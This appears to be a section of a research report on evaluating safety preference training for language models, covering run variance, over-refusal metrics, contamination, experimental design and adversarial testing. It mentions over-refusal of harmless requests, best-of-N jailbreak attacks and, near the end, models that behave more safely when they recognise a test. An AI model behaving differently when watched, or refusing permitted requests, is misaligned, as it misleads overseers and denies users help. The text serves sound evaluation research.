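Training adds a separate source of variation. Two runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets the order of the examples and some initial values, can produce models that differ in safety. In the three plain DPO runs on Qwen3-8B by Kumar and colleagues, the harmful response rate on AdvBench averaged 45.9%, with a standard deviation of 10.3 points. AdvBench has about 500 prompts, so the standard error from the choice of prompts is only about 2 points.

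For $S$ runs tested on the same $n$ prompts, the variance of the average is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{runs}}^2}{S}+\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}$$

With these figures, the standard error is 6.3 points. Using four times as many prompts would reduce it only to 6.1, whereas using nine training runs instead of three would reduce it to about 4.

Three runs also give a poor estimate of the variation itself, and the number of runs needed can differ by model. A standard 95% interval for Qwen3-8B's average from its three runs would be about 20% to 72%. Llama-3-8B's runs varied by only 1 point on the same benchmark, so its interval would be about 13% to 18%.

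### Harmless requests and general ability

A model can avoid harmful answers by refusing everything, which an over-refusal test detects, or by writing gibberish, which a capability test detects. Without both tests, a fall in harmful answers doesn't show that the model has learned to treat harmful requests differently from harmless ones.

Refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests together can show whether a model has become better at telling them apart or just more likely to refuse. Signal detection theory measures the separation as

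$$d'=z(\text{refusal rate on harmful requests})-z(\text{refusal rate on harmless requests})$$

where $z$ converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Three hypothetical models illustrate the difference:

| Model | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 5% | 1.9 |
| After recipe A | 90% | 30% | 1.8 |
| After recipe B | 90% | 5% | 2.9 |

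Recipe B improved the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, while recipe A only made it more cautious about everything. The two recipes would still look equally good if we measured only the harmful response rate.

Released models show a similar tension. In the tests by Deniz and colleagues, Claude 3.5 scored highest for safety on harmful requests (99.3) but refused about a third of the harmless ones. Across all 121 models, greater safety on harmful requests was weakly associated with answering fewer harmless ones (correlation −0.22).

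The harmless questions must also be hard enough to provoke refusals, which ordinary requests for recipes or summaries rarely do. A model that answers all 250 harmless questions in XSTest probably refuses fewer than 1.5% of similar questions, but it could still refuse many harder ones.

A capability test can likewise miss important kinds of damage. Kumar and colleagues used MMLU and HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most likely ending of a passage. Llama-3-8B scored 3.2 points lower on HellaSwag with their curriculum than with plain DPO, while the other two models scored slightly higher. Neither test requires the model to write an answer, and in the Egida experiment only a test with free-form answers revealed the damage to the largest Llama.

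### Saturated tests and familiar prompts

HarmBench can show that Dr.DPO and both versions of ShaPO beat DPO, but it can't rank the three because it is saturated, meaning that most models score close to the best possible result. MD-Judge flagged 2.0% of LLaMA-3-8B's answers as harmful after Dr.DPO and 0.5% after either version of ShaPO. With 200 prompts, that is four answers versus one. NVIDIA's judge flagged none in any of the three cases.

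Judge errors also limit what a robustness check can show. In the human check for *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, the main judge flagged 6 of the 170 answers that people considered safe. With such a judge, a model that never gave harmful answers could still score about 3.5%, so smaller differences may have nothing to do with safety.

When nearly all recipes pass a safety test, harder prompts or adaptive attacks can reveal differences between the recipes. A team that adopts these harder tests should still report results on the easy ones, because a recipe that fails an easy test has a serious problem.

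Contamination is a different problem. A model that has trained on the test prompts can learn to refuse those particular requests without learning much about others. This can easily happen by accident because public datasets share prompts. Egida, for example, includes 520 requests from AdvBench, 307 from HarmBench and 669 from Do-Not-Answer. A team that trained on Egida's released pairs and then tested on AdvBench would be testing partly on training material.

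The Manacá team searched its training data for sequences of 13 words that also appeared in its tests. It found overlaps in 73 of 15,026 test items, none of them in the safety tests. Most overlaps were standard legal phrases or old exam questions, though one training example contained nearly the whole story from an exam question. This kind of search misses paraphrases and translations, which can reveal as much about a test item as an exact copy.

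Some open models may have been trained on the public benchmarks before the experiment begins, and for most models only the original developer can search the training data to check. Comparing each model before and after the experiment's training removes part of any advantage this gives. Testing on new prompts that the researchers keep private until after training gives better protection.

### Choosing the training runs

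Testing a recipe on every combination of three datasets, three model sizes, three losses, and both offline and online sampling would take 54 training runs, or 162 with three seeds for each combination. Comparing the recipe with a rival in every combination would double that.

Choosing one baseline and changing one thing at a time takes much less compute. It requires eight combinations, or 24 runs with three seeds each. However, it assumes that the effects add up, and the results from Kumar and colleagues show that this assumption can be badly wrong.

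Take plain DPO on Qwen3-8B with the cleaned pairs as the baseline, with an average harmful response rate of 38.1%. Switching to Llama-3-8B lowers the rate by 15.9 points, and switching to BeaverTails raises it by 20.4. If the effects added up, Llama-3-8B trained on BeaverTails would have a rate of about 43%. The actual figure was 72.2%. Such an extra effect of a combination is called an interaction, and here it is almost 30 points:

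$$(72.2-22.2)-(58.5-38.1)=29.6$$

The comparisons by Janiak and colleagues and by Karouzos and colleagues also suggest that the effect of the loss depends on the model and the data. In the Qwen3 models, the benefit of the staged curriculum grew with model size. The effect of the dataset almost certainly depends on the sampling method, because an online run uses only the dataset's prompts and replaces its responses.

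A smaller design can keep all of these pairwise interactions by using two contrasting options for each factor:

- a clean dataset and a noisier one
- the smallest and the largest model
- DPO and IPO
- offline and online sampling

These give 16 combinations, or 32 runs with two seeds each. The team can then try the third dataset, the middle size and the third loss, each as a single change to one baseline, which adds six runs for a total of 38.

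The reduced design is also more precise than changing one thing at a time, because every run helps to estimate every main effect. The table gives standard errors as multiples of $\sigma$, the standard deviation between runs. It assumes that $\sigma$ is the same everywhere and uses only the 32 crossed runs for the reduced design:

| Design | Training runs | Error for the difference between two datasets | Error for an interaction |
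|---|---|---|---|
| One change at a time | 24 | 0.82σ | Can't estimate it |
| Reduced design | 38 | 0.35σ | 0.71σ |
| Full grid | 162 | 0.19σ | 0.47σ |

If runs vary by 10 points, as they did for Qwen3-8B on AdvBench, the reduced design estimates an interaction with a standard error of about 7 points. It would probably detect the 30-point interaction above but could easily miss one of 10 points. The repeated runs will show which combinations vary most, and the team can use any remaining computing time on those.

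A carefully chosen half of the 16 combinations, with three seeds each, would again take 24 runs. But each pairwise interaction would then be impossible to distinguish from another. For example, the interaction between data and size could not be separated from the one between loss and sampling. Zhang's second experiment, which used several judge models, has a similar problem. Measured harm was highest with GLM-5, but GLM-5 received only the wordings that had produced the highest rates with the original judge, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the model from that of its instructions.

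The check must also isolate the effect of each factor. This requires tuning each loss separately, using the same amount of data from each dataset, and using the same labeller for the offline and online pairs.

All the sizes in this design come from one model family. Family mattered more than size in the Egida experiment, so a team with limited resources might learn more from testing similarly sized models from two families than from testing two sizes of one family.

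### What different results would justify

The conclusion depends on the pattern across the runs as well as on the average gain:

| Result | What the team could conclude |
|---|---|
| Large gains in every combination, with small interactions | The recipe works across the tested datasets, sizes, losses and sampling methods in this family |
| Gains everywhere, but much larger with one dataset | The direction carries over, but the size of the gain belongs to each dataset |
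| DPO is safer with one dataset and IPO with the other | Neither loss is safer in general, so a developer should choose the data first and then compare losses |
| More harmful answers in one combination, in both runs | The recipe can backfire, if further runs and a second judge confirm the result |
| Fewer harmful answers, but many more refusals of harmless requests | The model has become more cautious, perhaps without distinguishing requests any better |
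| No clear difference between offline and online training | Any average difference is probably small, within the limits of the confidence interval |

The last result is easy to overstate. If runs vary by 10 points, an estimated difference of zero between offline and online training would have a 95% interval of roughly ±7.5 points. To call two methods equivalent, a team should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then check that the whole interval lies within that limit.

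The most important comparisons should also be chosen beforehand. The design allows ten main comparisons, four of single factors and six of pairwise interactions. If none had a real effect and all were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% level would be 40%, and using several benchmarks and judges would raise it further. Manacá used the Holm–Bonferroni method, a standard correction for this, when comparing its model with four others.

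Even a successful robustness check covers only the datasets, model sizes and training objectives tested. PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails come from overlapping research groups and share many prompts, so success on both is little evidence of how a model would handle, for example, harmful requests when it acts as an agent that controls a computer. Results at 1.7 and 8 billion parameters support a cautious guess about 4 billion, but a much weaker one about 400 billion.

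### Attackers and models that recognise a test

A low average rate of harmful answers doesn't limit how badly a model can do in the worst case. If a model gives no harmful answers to 400 prompts, its rate on similar prompts is probably below 1%. But an attacker looks for the prompts that do produce harmful answers. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, but some attacks make far more than 100. The best-of-N attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* tried up to 10,000 variations of a request.

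A failed attack is evidence only about that attack at that level of effort. Kumar and colleagues ran a single random search for each request and note that a larger search could succeed more often. Resistance to one attack is also weak evidence of resistance to others. In the jailbreak tests by Deniz and colleagues, the average gap between a model's best and worst categories was 47 points. An attack's reported success can also be too high, because repeated attempts give the judge more chances to mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one.

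A harmful response rate also does not distinguish minor harm from catastrophic harm. A model that once gives workable instructions for a biological weapon gets the same score as one that once writes an insult. For the most dangerous requests, a team needs separate tests and should examine each failure.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Evaluations in 2026 found that the newest large models often suspect they are being tested. Most preference-training experiments use smaller open models, which this evidence doesn't cover, and suspicion alone doesn't prove that a model behaves worse outside tests. But if a model does behave more safely during tests, adding datasets, losses or seeds won't reveal the difference as long as every evaluation looks like a test.

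AdvBench's blunt, one-line commands are probably easy to recognise as tests. Researchers can instead place harmful requests in realistic conversations, or give the same request with and without signs of a test. If the model is safer when the signs are present, its benchmark score overstates its safety in ordinary use. If its behaviour doesn't change, it may still have recognised the test from a sign left in both versions.
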